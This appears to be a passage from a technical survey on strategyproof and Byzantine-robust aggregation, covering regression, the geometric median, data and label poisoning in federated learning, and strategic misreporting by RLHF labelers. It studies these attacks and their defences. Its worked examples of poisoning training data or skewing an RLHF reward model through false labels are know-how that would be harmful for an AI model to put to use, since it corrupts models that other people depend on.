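Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz ran a 2015 laboratory study to test whether people respond to these incentives. According to Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant line, as the theory predicts. But the number of false reports does not measure the damage, because many lies have no effect under a resistant line, just as C can report 28 to a median without moving it.

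If an organization keeps least squares anyway, its agents are playing a game when they report labels. Hossain and Shah extended their analysis of the mean to regressions in which reports must stay within fixed limits, including least squares with or without a smooth convex penalty. As with the mean, an equilibrium always exists, and all equilibria produce the same predictions. A strategyproof rule could also produce those predictions from honest labels.

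These predictions can be very inaccurate. When agents' reports are used to estimate a single number, the ratio of the squared error in equilibrium to the honest optimum has an upper limit that depends on the number of agents. Hossain and Shah show that in a regression this ratio has no upper limit.

Two stores are enough to show this. Suppose again that predictions are proportional to floor area, that the stores have areas of 1 and 9, and that reports must lie between 0 and 100. The small store's true label is 10.98 and the large store's is 100. With honest reports, least squares has a total squared error of 0.018. In equilibrium, the small store reports 0 and gets a prediction equal to its true label. The large store already reports the maximum, so it cannot respond, and its prediction falls to 98.8. The total squared error rises to 1.49, which is 82 times as large. If the large store were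 $X$ times the size of the small one, suitable labels would make this ratio $1+X^2$.

As with the mean, the ratio is extreme because the agents almost agree. Still, the leverage-weighted rule would have had an error of only 0.0184 here, about 1% above the optimum.

### Agents with several labels

Zara's managers sent in numbers for hundreds of items. If a company fits one regression to many products, each manager controls many labels, so minimizing absolute error is no longer strategyproof.

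Dekel and colleagues give an example in which a rule chooses the number with the lowest total absolute error across two agents' labels. Agent 1's labels are 1, 1 and 0, and agent 2's are 0, 0 and 1. Every number from 0 to 1 ties, and the tie-break picks 0, so agent 1's average error is ⅔. If agent 1 reports its third label as 1, the rule returns 1, and agent 1's true average error falls to ⅓ because the result now matches two of its true labels instead of one.

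Their remedy, project-and-fit, finds the model that best fits each agent's own labels, replaces those labels with the model's predictions, and then fits one model to all the replaced labels. Agent 1's labels become 1, 1 and 1, and agent 2's become 0, 0 and 0, so neither can gain by changing its own labels. The rule is group strategyproof when the model is a single number or a line through the origin with one feature.

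Relabeling reduces accuracy because it erases disagreement within an agent's own data. Suppose agent 1 has 51 labels of 0 and 50 of 1, while all 101 of agent 2's labels are 1. Relabeling changes all of agent 1's labels to 0, leaving 101 zeros and 101 ones, and the tie-break picks 0. The total absolute error on the original labels is 151, compared with 51 for predicting 1. Dekel and colleagues prove that the error is never more than 3 times the minimum possible, and that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a smaller ratio.

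Project-and-fit does not prevent an agent from gaining by lying when the model is a line with an intercept. Suppose agent 1 has the (feature, label) points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and agent 2 has (1, 1) and (2, 0). A line fits each agent's two points exactly, so the relabeling changes nothing, and the rule returns the line $x/4$. Agent 2's average error is 0.625. If agent 2 reports its second label as 1, the rule returns a flat line at 1, and the agent's average error on its true labels falls to 0.5.

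Dekel and colleagues doubt that any reasonably accurate rule without payments can be even approximately strategyproof for such models. With payments, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is strategyproof for any loss function. Each agent pays an amount equal to the other agents' loss, so it gains nothing by improving its own fit at their expense. Groups of agents may still profit by lying together.

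## The geometric median against malicious and self-interested contributors

When agents choose a single number, the ordinary median protects against both self-interested and malicious agents. No agent can gain by misreporting its preferred value, and a few extreme reports hardly move the result. But most models have many parameters. The geometric median, the best-known extension of the median to several parameters, protects well against malicious agents but not fully against self-interested ones.

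The geometric median of the reports $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to them,

$$\sum_i \lVert z - x_i \rVert.$$

As with the ordinary median, every agent pulls $z$ toward its own report with the same force, one unit, and $z$ settles where the pulls cancel. If $z$ lies on an agent's report, that agent can hold it there against any force of up to one unit.

A server can apply the geometric median to the agents' ideal models or to the gradients they send in each round. If each agent's loss is the squared distance between the shared model and that agent's ideal model, both methods lead to the same model, because the geometric median of the gradients is zero exactly when the shared model is the geometric median of the ideal models.

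### Malicious minorities

A single report can move the mean anywhere. To do the same to the geometric median, malicious agents must make up at least half of the group. Suppose $b$ of $n$ agents collude, and the honest reports all lie within a distance $r$ of some center. If the result were at a larger distance $D$ from the center, each honest agent would pull it back with a force of at least $\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2}$ in the direction of the center. The colluders can resist with a total force of at most $b$, so the result can stay there only if

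$$D \le r\,\frac{n-b}{\sqrt{n(n-2b)}}.$$

If three of ten agents collude, the result stays within $1.11r$ of the center, and if 49 of a hundred collude, it stays within $3.6r$.

Research on Byzantine agents uses a similar guarantee for training as a whole. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, assume that at most $b < n/2$ of $n$ agents are Byzantine. They call an aggregation rule $(b,\kappa)$-robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is always at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest reports.

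A smaller $\kappa$ is better, but no rule can get below $b/(n-2b)$. Suppose ten agents, of whom three may be malicious, report seven 0s and three 1s. If the seven who reported 0 are the honest ones, they agree completely, so the rule must return 0. But the honest agents could also be the three who reported 1 and four of the others. Their average is 3/7, so the squared error is 9/49. Their variance is 12/49, so $\kappa$ must be at least 3/4, which is $b/(n-2b)$ for $n=10$ and $b=3$.

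The error that remains after training depends on heterogeneity. Let $\nabla f$ be the average of the honest agents' true gradients. Ruan and colleagues allow the individual gradients to differ from it by up to $G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ in mean square. $G$ captures the disagreement that remains even at the best common model, and $B$ captures how much the disagreement grows elsewhere. They prove that training brings the average of $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ down to a floor on the order of

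$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

and that no better guarantee is possible if all one knows about the rule is its $\kappa$. Leaving out constant factors, the best possible $\kappa$ gives these floors:

| Malicious agents among 100 | Smallest possible $\kappa$ | Floor if $B=0$ | Floor if $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | $0.125\,G^2$ | $0.14\,G^2$ |
| 30 | 0.75 | $0.75\,G^2$ | $3\,G^2$ |
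| 45 | 4.5 | $4.5\,G^2$ | No guarantee |

Agents usually compute gradients on small random batches of their data, and the resulting noise raises the error floor further. Ruan and colleagues show that this extra error disappears over time if each agent sends a running average of its recent gradients, but the error due to heterogeneity remains.

The geometric median has a larger $\kappa$ than the best possible rule, and its $\kappa$ stays high even if nobody is malicious, so a server that uses it loses accuracy even without attackers. If 51 honest agents report 0 and 50 report 1, the geometric median is 0, while the average is 0.495. The squared error is 98% of the variance of the reports.

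The rule also becomes harder to compute when there is no central server. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) studies clients who exchange gradients directly and must agree on a result. The clients can't know which reports are honest, so they can only approximate the honest clients' geometric median. The proposed method has an error of at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the unavoidable uncertainty, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that factor is 2,000, so the guarantee alone is weak. In experiments with ten clients whose data differed, one of them Byzantine, the method still reached over 78% accuracy in every setting.

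### What one self-interested agent can gain

None of these guarantees makes honesty the best choice. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) measures how much an agent can gain by misreporting its ideal. The measure is the distance between the agent's ideal and the result when the agent is honest, divided by the same distance when it tells its best lie. A ratio of 1 means the agent gains nothing by lying.

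Three agents, P, Q and R, share a model with two parameters. P wants (0, 0), R wants (0, 10), and Q wants a point extremely far to the right. Each agent pulls the result toward its ideal with equal strength, and three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. Q always pulls to the right, so the result must lie on the line that rises from P's ideal at 60 degrees.

If everyone is honest, the result is about (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 away from R's ideal. If R reports (0, 15) instead, the result moves up the line to (4.3, 7.5). This is the point on the line closest to R's ideal, at a distance of 5. The ratio of the two distances is $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15.

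R cannot pull harder by exaggerating, but it can pull in a different direction. With a single parameter there are only two directions, and exaggerating does not change which way an agent pulls.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the ratio holds for every set of reports. Their proof uses a large group of agents who disagree a lot about one parameter and hardly at all about another, so their reports lie almost on a line. Moving the result slightly along the line hardly changes the agents' pulls, since most still point straight left or right, but moving it slightly off the line turns many of the pulls back toward the line. An additional agent can therefore shift the result much further along the line than across it, and the points it can reach form a flat ellipse. An honest agent pulls straight toward its ideal, which generally doesn't bring the result to the point of the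 ellipse closest to that ideal. It can bring the result closer by pulling more along the line, where its pull has more effect.

The possible gain depends on how flat the ellipse is. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio between the largest and the smallest curvature of the others' total distance around its minimum. For an agent with little influence, the largest possible ratio is

$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}},$$

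which is 1 if $\Lambda = 1$, 1.25 if $\Lambda = 4$ and 5.05 if $\Lambda = 100$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this formula for two parameters and give only a range for more, but it holds for any number. If a symmetric matrix $S$ has eigenvalues between $m$ and $M$, then $(S-m)(M-S)$ has no negative eigenvalues, and so

$$(m+M)\,x^\top S x \;\ge\; \lVert Sx\rVert^2 + mM\lVert x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{mM}\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert Sx\rVert.$$

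This limits the angle between $x$ and $Sx$, which determines the gain.

An agent's gain is again limited when many agents report independently. Suppose the other agents' reports are drawn independently from one smooth probability distribution over at least five parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, with high probability, no agent can gain noticeably more than the formula allows when $\Lambda$ is calculated from that distribution.

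For most agents, the gain is much smaller still. Suppose a thousand other agents report on five parameters, and their reports follow a standard normal distribution. One more agent can move the geometric median by only about 0.0024, whatever it reports. If its ideal is one unit away, it can't get the result noticeably closer by reporting honestly or by lying. In a large group, a high ratio is possible only for an agent whose ideal is already very close to the result, and which therefore has little to gain. The proof that the ratio has no limit also requires the agent's ideal to be in a very precise place.

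An experiment by El-Mhamdi and colleagues is consistent with this. They drew 500,000 reports on two parameters from a normal distribution and gave 1% of the voting power to manipulators with a common ideal. The manipulators' gain rose as the reports became more stretched out, but it stayed below 20% even when one parameter varied 40 times as much as the other. In that case, the formula gives a $\Lambda$ of only about 4 and a gain of at most 26%. The search for the best lie was approximate, so it may have missed the maximum gain.

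### The pull of the most polarized parameter

Small individual gains could still add up if everybody pursues them. An agent gains by emphasizing the parameter on which the others are most divided. If many agents do this, their reports lie even closer to a line, $\Lambda$ rises, and the next agent has more reason to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues fear a spiral that ends with the vote ignoring everything except the most polarized parameter, but this is a conjecture, since they don't calculate where the process would stop. In a large group, an agent might also find that the gain isn't worth the effort of working out the best lie.

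The incentive is stronger if agents care most about the polarized parameter, as people often do. If $\Lambda$ is 4 and an agent cares three times as much about that parameter as about the other, the largest possible ratio rises from 1.25 to 3.08.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a skewed geometric median to counteract this. The server stretches or compresses the space of parameters, computes the geometric median there, and transforms the result back. If it chooses the transformation well, agents pull less strongly along the polarized parameter and more strongly along the others. In a large group, an agent then has nothing to gain by lying if the curvature in each direction is proportional to the square of the weight the agent gives that direction. (The theorem as printed has a square root instead of a square, but the paper's own example uses the square.)

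The paper leaves open whether a suitable transformation always exists and how to find it. Also, if agents weight the parameters differently, a single transformation would remove the incentive for some and leave it for others.

### Strategyproof rules for several parameters

A simpler option is to take the median of each parameter separately. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if agents want to minimize their distance from the result, because a lie about one parameter affects only that parameter's median and can't move it closer to the value the agent wants.

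However, the coordinate-wise median can produce results that nobody wants. Suppose three agents divide a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. Their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing and is 1 away from each ideal. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget and is 0.82 away from each ideal.

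There are few alternatives. In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984), Kim and Roush proved that with two parameters and agents who care only about distance, any strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats the agents alike must take a median of each coordinate separately, possibly with phantoms, after some rotation of the axes. With three or more parameters, such rules can't always avoid results that, like the empty budget, leave every agent worse off than necessary.

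Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, allowed agents to care more about some parameters than others. They assumed that each agent has one ideal point, which can be anywhere in the space, and that its preference about one parameter does not depend on the values of the others. They also required the rule to choose any ideal that all agents share. A strategyproof rule must then decide each parameter separately, using a strategyproof rule for one number. This does not follow if agents care only about plain distance from their ideal points. In Border and Jordan's example, one agent's ideal fixes the corner of a wedge, and another agent gets its favorite point inside the wedge. That rule is strategyproof, but it treats the two agents differently.

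Border and Jordan proved that if agents can have any quadratic loss with small interactions between parameters, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships, in which one agent always gets its ideal parameters.

For example, suppose P decides the first parameter and R the second. R wants (10, 10), and its loss is the squared distance from that point. P's ideal is (0, 0), but its loss is $x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, so for a given $x_2$ it prefers $x_1 = -0.1x_2$. If the rule sets $x_1$ to P's ideal value of 0, P gains by asking for −1, because $x_2$ is 10. If the rule instead accounts for the interaction by setting $x_1$ to $-0.1x_2$, R gains by asking for 8.9 instead of 10. This moves $x_1$ from −1 to −0.89 and reduces R's loss from 121 to 119.8.

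*Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Zhou, 1991) reached the same conclusion for a broader class of preferences. If agents can have any continuous and convex preferences and the decision has more than one dimension, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial. This extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a similar result about elections.

These results matter for machine learning because the parameters of a model usually interact. A client that fits a linear regression has a quadratic loss, in which the parameters interact whenever the client's features are correlated. No rule without payments can therefore be strategyproof for all such clients unless it always picks the same client's preferred model or sometimes rejects a model that they all want. The strategyproof regressions for store managers avoid this problem because each manager cares about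 only one number, the prediction for their own store.

### False data and false gradients

A user's choice between false gradients and false data does not reliably show whether they are malicious or self-interested. In the personalized learning that Farhadkhani and colleagues analyze, invented data can bring the shared model as close as a user likes to any target that false gradients can reach. Their proof assumes a constant learning rate and false gradients that converge over time.

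Checking gradients thus doesn't reduce the set of models a manipulator can reach. Even seeing the data might not help the server, because when a question has no clear right answer, a user can insist that its data reflect its honest opinion. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

The equivalence concerns the trained model and doesn't cover how well that model works on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, note that *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) found similar guarantees on training error for false data and arbitrary false gradients. They studied stability, meaning how much the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. An unstable model may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

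For convex losses and a robust rule that is optimal for training error, $f$ manipulators among $n$ agents add instability on the order of $f/(n-f)$ if they can falsify only their data. If they are Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, and make up at least a third of the group, the worst case is at least on the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. When the number of manipulators among a hundred agents rises from 40 to 49, $f/(n-f)$ grows by 44%, while $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ becomes three and a half times as large. Byzantine agents do more damage because they can watch the training and react to a tiny change in the honest data. An agent that has falsified its data must keep using that data, and it can send only gradients that real training would produce.

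If manipulators can do only limited damage, a robust rule may do more harm than they do. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider agents who falsify only their labels, such as email users who mark spam as legitimate. This limits how far their gradients can be from the honest average. Suppose six honest agents have a gradient of 0, four have a gradient of 10, and one manipulator also sends 10. The honest average is 4. With the manipulator included, the mean is about 4.5 and the median is 0. Peng and colleagues prove that if the honest agents' data differ enough, the mean's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever the share of manipulators.

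### Honest minorities

In that example, the median ignored four honest agents. The geometric median can do the same when a model has many parameters. If 60 agents want one model and 40 want another, it returns the model that the 60 want, because they outnumber the other 40. The result is the same whether the 40 are conspirators or hospitals with unusual patients. The mean would move the model 40% of the way toward the one the minority wants, again in both cases.

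Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that rejecting outliers can be unethical because, on contested questions, it means ignoring the views of minorities. A designer might give disadvantaged groups more weight to make the model fairer, but *Fairis* (2026) points out that a rational adversary can exploit that rule too.

Better filters cannot fully resolve this, but incentives could help by discouraging manipulators from sending false reports. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) takes this approach and examines how rules, metrics and audits affect participants' reasons to manipulate or cooperate. It does not propose a new aggregation rule.

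### Robustness and learning from others

*On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that the problem is more fundamental, because agents join to learn something they don't already know, while the filters work best when there is nothing new to learn.

Some filters reject or shrink updates that are too far from a reference point, such as the other updates. A strict limit holds back honest agents as well as malicious ones, and a loose limit lets both through. A patient manipulator can also stay below the limit and make many small changes. In an experiment on handwritten digits with such a filter, a limit of 0.5 prevented the model from learning even when nobody was malicious. With a limit of 5, the model learned quickly, but an attacker could also take it over quickly.

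Other filters test how an update affects the model's predictions. An agent needs good data to run such a test reliably, but agents with good data gain little from collaborating. Those with the most to learn are the easiest to deceive because they lack the data to test updates well.

Raynal and Troncoso also repeated a published study on predicting diabetes, with two malicious users among ten. Under all three filters they tested, the honest users ended up with models that predicted that no patient had diabetes. The models' error rate of 32% nonetheless matched the best result in the original study.

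Other results weaken part of this argument. A manipulator that makes many small changes also has to overcome the honest agents, whose gradients push the model back. Ruan and colleagues' theorem covers both effects. If a rule satisfies the robustness condition and $\kappa B^2$ is small enough, malicious agents cannot keep the model where the honest average gradient is far above the floor, however many rounds they have. Experiments by Cambus and colleagues also show that a model can learn from differing data despite a Byzantine client, although they used simpler attacks, such as reversed gradients.

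Neither solves the problem in the diabetes example. The floor can be high when the agents' data differ a lot. The theorem also covers only the honest agents' average loss, which can be low even if the model fails every patient with a rare condition.

The table compares the two kinds of manipulation as researchers usually model them.

| | Byzantine agents | Strategic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Unknown, so the analysis assumes the most harmful behavior | A better outcome for themselves, such as a model closer to their ideal |
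| Number of manipulators assumed | Less than half of the agents | Possibly all agents, though many results cover only one agent lying at a time |
| Response to incentives | None assumed | They lie only when, and as far as, it pays |
| Type of guarantee | A limit on the error, whatever the manipulators send | Honesty is the best choice, or lying gains little |
| Typical failure | Large errors when honest agents' data differ, and honest minorities lose their influence | Agents want something the designer did not expect, or they collude |
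| Geometric median | No minority can move the result wherever it likes | Lying can pay, but usually very little in a large group |

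## Labelers who disagree about how an AI model should behave

Chatbot developers also train one model on reports from many people, but these reports are opinions about how the model should behave. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers see a prompt with two possible replies and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every reply $y$ a score $r(y)$ such that labelers prefer $y$ to $y'$ with a probability of about

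$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure treats disagreement between labelers as noise around a shared standard. If labelers want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to a vote among them.

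### Underrating a rival reply

Suppose three labelers value three possible replies as follows:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 |

If all three report these values and the developer adds them up, B wins. But labeler 1 can report a value of 0 for B. B's reported sum then falls to 1.5, so A wins and labeler 1 gets a value of 1 instead of 0.6. The true total falls from 2.1 to 1.9, and labeler 3 bears most of the loss.

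In practice, labelers usually compare replies instead of rating them. Comparisons can still reveal how strong a preference is, since the formula assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. If comparisons reveal only the order, labeler 1 can achieve at most a three-way tie here, but lying can still help in other cases. Halpern and colleagues show that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank replies by how often they win against a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

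Suppose two labelers rank four replies A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each labeler gives a reply one point for every reply ranked below it, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third labeler reports B, C, D, A instead, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

The lie works because the chatbot always gives the reply with the most points. If it chose replies at random in proportion to their points, the third labeler would do best by honestly giving the most points to the replies they liked most. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their model chooses between two replies at random, with probabilities fitted to everyone's pooled labels. Pooled RLHF is then strategyproof if honest labelers always choose the reply they prefer. However, developers usually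 then train the chatbot toward high scores, and the more strongly they do so, the closer it comes to always giving the top reply.

### The damage one labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a setting in which each of $k$ labelers compares $n$ pairs of replies. A reply has $d$ known features, such as its length or politeness, and labeler $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta_i$. A strategic labeler answers as if they had different weights.

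They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One maximizes the labelers' total reward. Suppose labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second. Reply $a$ has half a unit of each feature, and reply $b$ has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labelers report honestly, the total is 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, so the method picks $a$. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for $a$ falls to 0.5 and the method picks $b$, which raises labeler 1's actual reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

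The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler. Labeler 1 can manipulate it with nearly the same lie, by pretending that $a$ would give them no reward.

A single lie can also ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose nine labelers each value reply $a$ at 1/9 and reply $b$ at 0, while a tenth values $b$ at 0.01 and $a$ at 0. Reply $b$ also has a lot of a feature nobody cares about, such as rhyme. The tenth labeler claims to value rhyme so much that $b$ appears to be worth slightly more to them than $a$ is to the other nine combined. Reply $b$ then wins, and the total true value falls from 1 to 0.01.

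This example, adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, works only if the tenth labeler can claim a preference about nine times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could prevent that by putting all labelers' rewards on the same scale, but this would not stop labeler 1 in the example with A, B and C, where everyone's values already run from 0 to 1.

### The limit on strategyproof methods

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that most voting rules reward lying in some situations. Their theorem covers rules that let voters rank the alternatives in any order and then choose one winner without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the possible winners. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof.

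Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that with $k$ labelers, a strategyproof RLHF method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the highest possible total reward. For methods that don't use chance, the argument goes like this:

1. Give every reply a feature of its own, so that labelers can value the replies in any way at all. Choosing a reply is then an ordinary election.
2. If only two replies can ever win, the labelers might all see almost no value in either.
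3. If more than two can win, the method is a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator values their favorite reply at 1 and their second choice at almost 1. Everyone else values the dictator's second choice at 1 and the dictator's favorite at almost nothing.
4. The dictator's favorite wins with a total of about 1, when the second choice would have given almost $k$.

With a thousand labelers, the method could thus achieve only 0.1% of the possible total.

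A different theorem, which Gibbard published in 1977, covers rules that use voters' rankings to set each alternative's chance of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof only if no voter can ever gain in expectation by misreporting their ranking, however strong the preferences behind it. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of "unilateral" rules, in which only one voter's ranking matters, and "duple" rules, in which only two fixed alternatives can win. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) states a later version of the theorem.

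The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues uses dictatorships where Gibbard has unilateral rules, which leaves a gap because a unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. It could toss a coin between one voter's top two choices. In the proof's worst case for lotteries, one reply is everyone's second choice and almost as good as their first. The coin toss would select that reply half the time and achieve about half the possible total, far more than $1/k$. For methods that use only rankings, a different example can close the gap. If each labeler has enough favorites that nobody else values, and ranks the widely liked reply just below them, that reply's chance of winning can be arbitrarily small.

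A second gap in the proof is harder to fix. The proof assigns one fixed set of values to each ranking, so it shows only that labelers with exactly those values can't gain by lying. Gibbard's theorem requires this for all values that fit the ranking. The difference doesn't matter for methods that don't use chance, because a better result is then just a higher-ranked one. But a lottery can depend on how strongly labelers prefer one reply to another, and the proof does not establish the $1/k$ limit for lotteries that do.

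The limit also describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. A random dictatorship picks a labeler by lot and gives that person's favorite reply, so nobody has a reason to lie. In the example with A, B and C, its expected total is 1.67, or 79% of the best possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, measuring welfare by how much people gain compared with a coin toss between the two options:

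| Choices about | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot reply is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where opinions were more evenly split. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss can approach 100% if a small group feels strongly about something that a large majority mildly opposes, but none of the four datasets looked like that.

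They find other strategyproof methods, such as a majority vote on each pair of replies. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because each vote has only two alternatives and they assume a labeler's welfare is the sum over all the pairs. A chatbot that writes its own replies has many more than two options.

### A median of estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gets around the $1/k$ limit by assuming more about the problem. It works in four steps:

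1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind the labeler's answers.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median weight of each feature separately.
4. Choose the chatbot behavior with the best guaranteed reward, meaning its reward under whichever of these medians is least favorable to it.

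The main assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently within fixed limits, which means the achievable averages of the features form a hyperrectangle. If the weights were known exactly, the best chatbot would have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the median weights matter, so with an odd number of labelers the method is a majority vote on each feature, and no labeler gains by lying.

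If the features compete, a labeler can again gain by lying. Suppose a reply has room for either detail or caution, and three labelers give them weights of (5, 4), (3, 6) and (1, 2). The medians are 3 and 4, so the chatbot is cautious. The first labeler, who prefers detail, can report a weight of 0 for caution. The median for caution then falls to 2 and the chatbot becomes detailed, which raises the first labeler's reward from 4 to 5 but lowers the three labelers' total from 12 to 9. Border and Jordan's results showed that medians of several parameters have the same weakness when the parameters interact.

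Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer must estimate the weights from noisy answers. Someone with a slight preference for short replies might choose the shorter one 55% of the time. Over 57 comparisons, there is about a 22% chance that this person chooses the longer reply more often and so appears to prefer long ones. They can avoid this by always choosing the shorter reply, which exaggerates their preference but mainly makes their vote clearer.

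Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, lying gains a labeler at most an amount on the order of $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$. Here $\kappa$ describes coverage, and it is large if the labeler's examples vary too little in some feature to reveal its weight. The total reward per labeler falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

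leaving out constants and logarithms, where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage only for the best chatbot. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimating the weights.

The second term grows with the number of labelers. If $\kappa^*$ is 1, the two terms are equal when $n = k^3$, so a hundred labelers would each have to make a million comparisons to reach that point. In the chatbot dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people made 57 on average. The method may do better in practice than this bound, but the bound guarantees little when each person makes so few comparisons.

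The first term also depends on an assumption used in the proof but missing from the theorem, namely that the median approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 4. The mean weight is 1, so jokes would raise the total reward. But the median is −1, so the method removes them, however many labelers take part.

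### Limits on group influence

A developer might settle for limiting what a lie can achieve. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider the group of labelers who share a favorite reply. If the group makes up a share $w$ of all labelers, then whatever its members report, the chatbot should give their favorite with a probability of at most

$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1, \quad \gamma_1 > 0.$$

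With $\gamma_1 = 1$, lying can never get a group more than its share. With $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, a group with 20% of the labelers could still get its favorite chosen 60% of the time. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because it only limits how much members can gain by lying.

RLHF that always gives the top-scoring reply fails even the loosest version. In the example with four replies, one labeler out of three got their favorite every time by lying. Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, but the developer can't compute it from pooled comparisons. If half the labelers rank three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet random dictatorship should pick A half the time in the first case and never in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent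 with the comparisons and choose a chatbot that suits those sizes.

### Aggregating whole rankings

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that treating a reward model's whole ranking of replies as the outcome does little to avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Lederer assumes that voters want the final ranking to have the smallest possible Kemeny distance from their own, which is the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree. In the example with four replies, the honest result A, B, C, D disagrees with the third labeler's ranking on one pair, but the lie changes the result to B, A, C, D, which matches that labeler's ranking exactly.

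Lederer proves that no deterministic rule can be strategyproof in this sense if it treats all voters alike and ranks one alternative above another whenever every voter does. The theorem applies if there are five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer search settled the smallest cases, and the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem. With three or fewer alternatives, strategyproof rules exist, such as the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings.

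Some rules limit the gain from lying better than others. Lederer measures this gain by dividing the number of pairs of alternatives on which a voter agrees with the result after lying by the number after voting honestly. For the Borda count, this ratio has no upper limit, because a voter who agrees with the honest result on no pair can sometimes gain by lying. With ten alternatives, the highest possible ratio is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule and 8 for a rule that sorts alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them. However, the latter rule lets a single voter push any alternative toward the bottom.

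### Whether labelers act on the incentive

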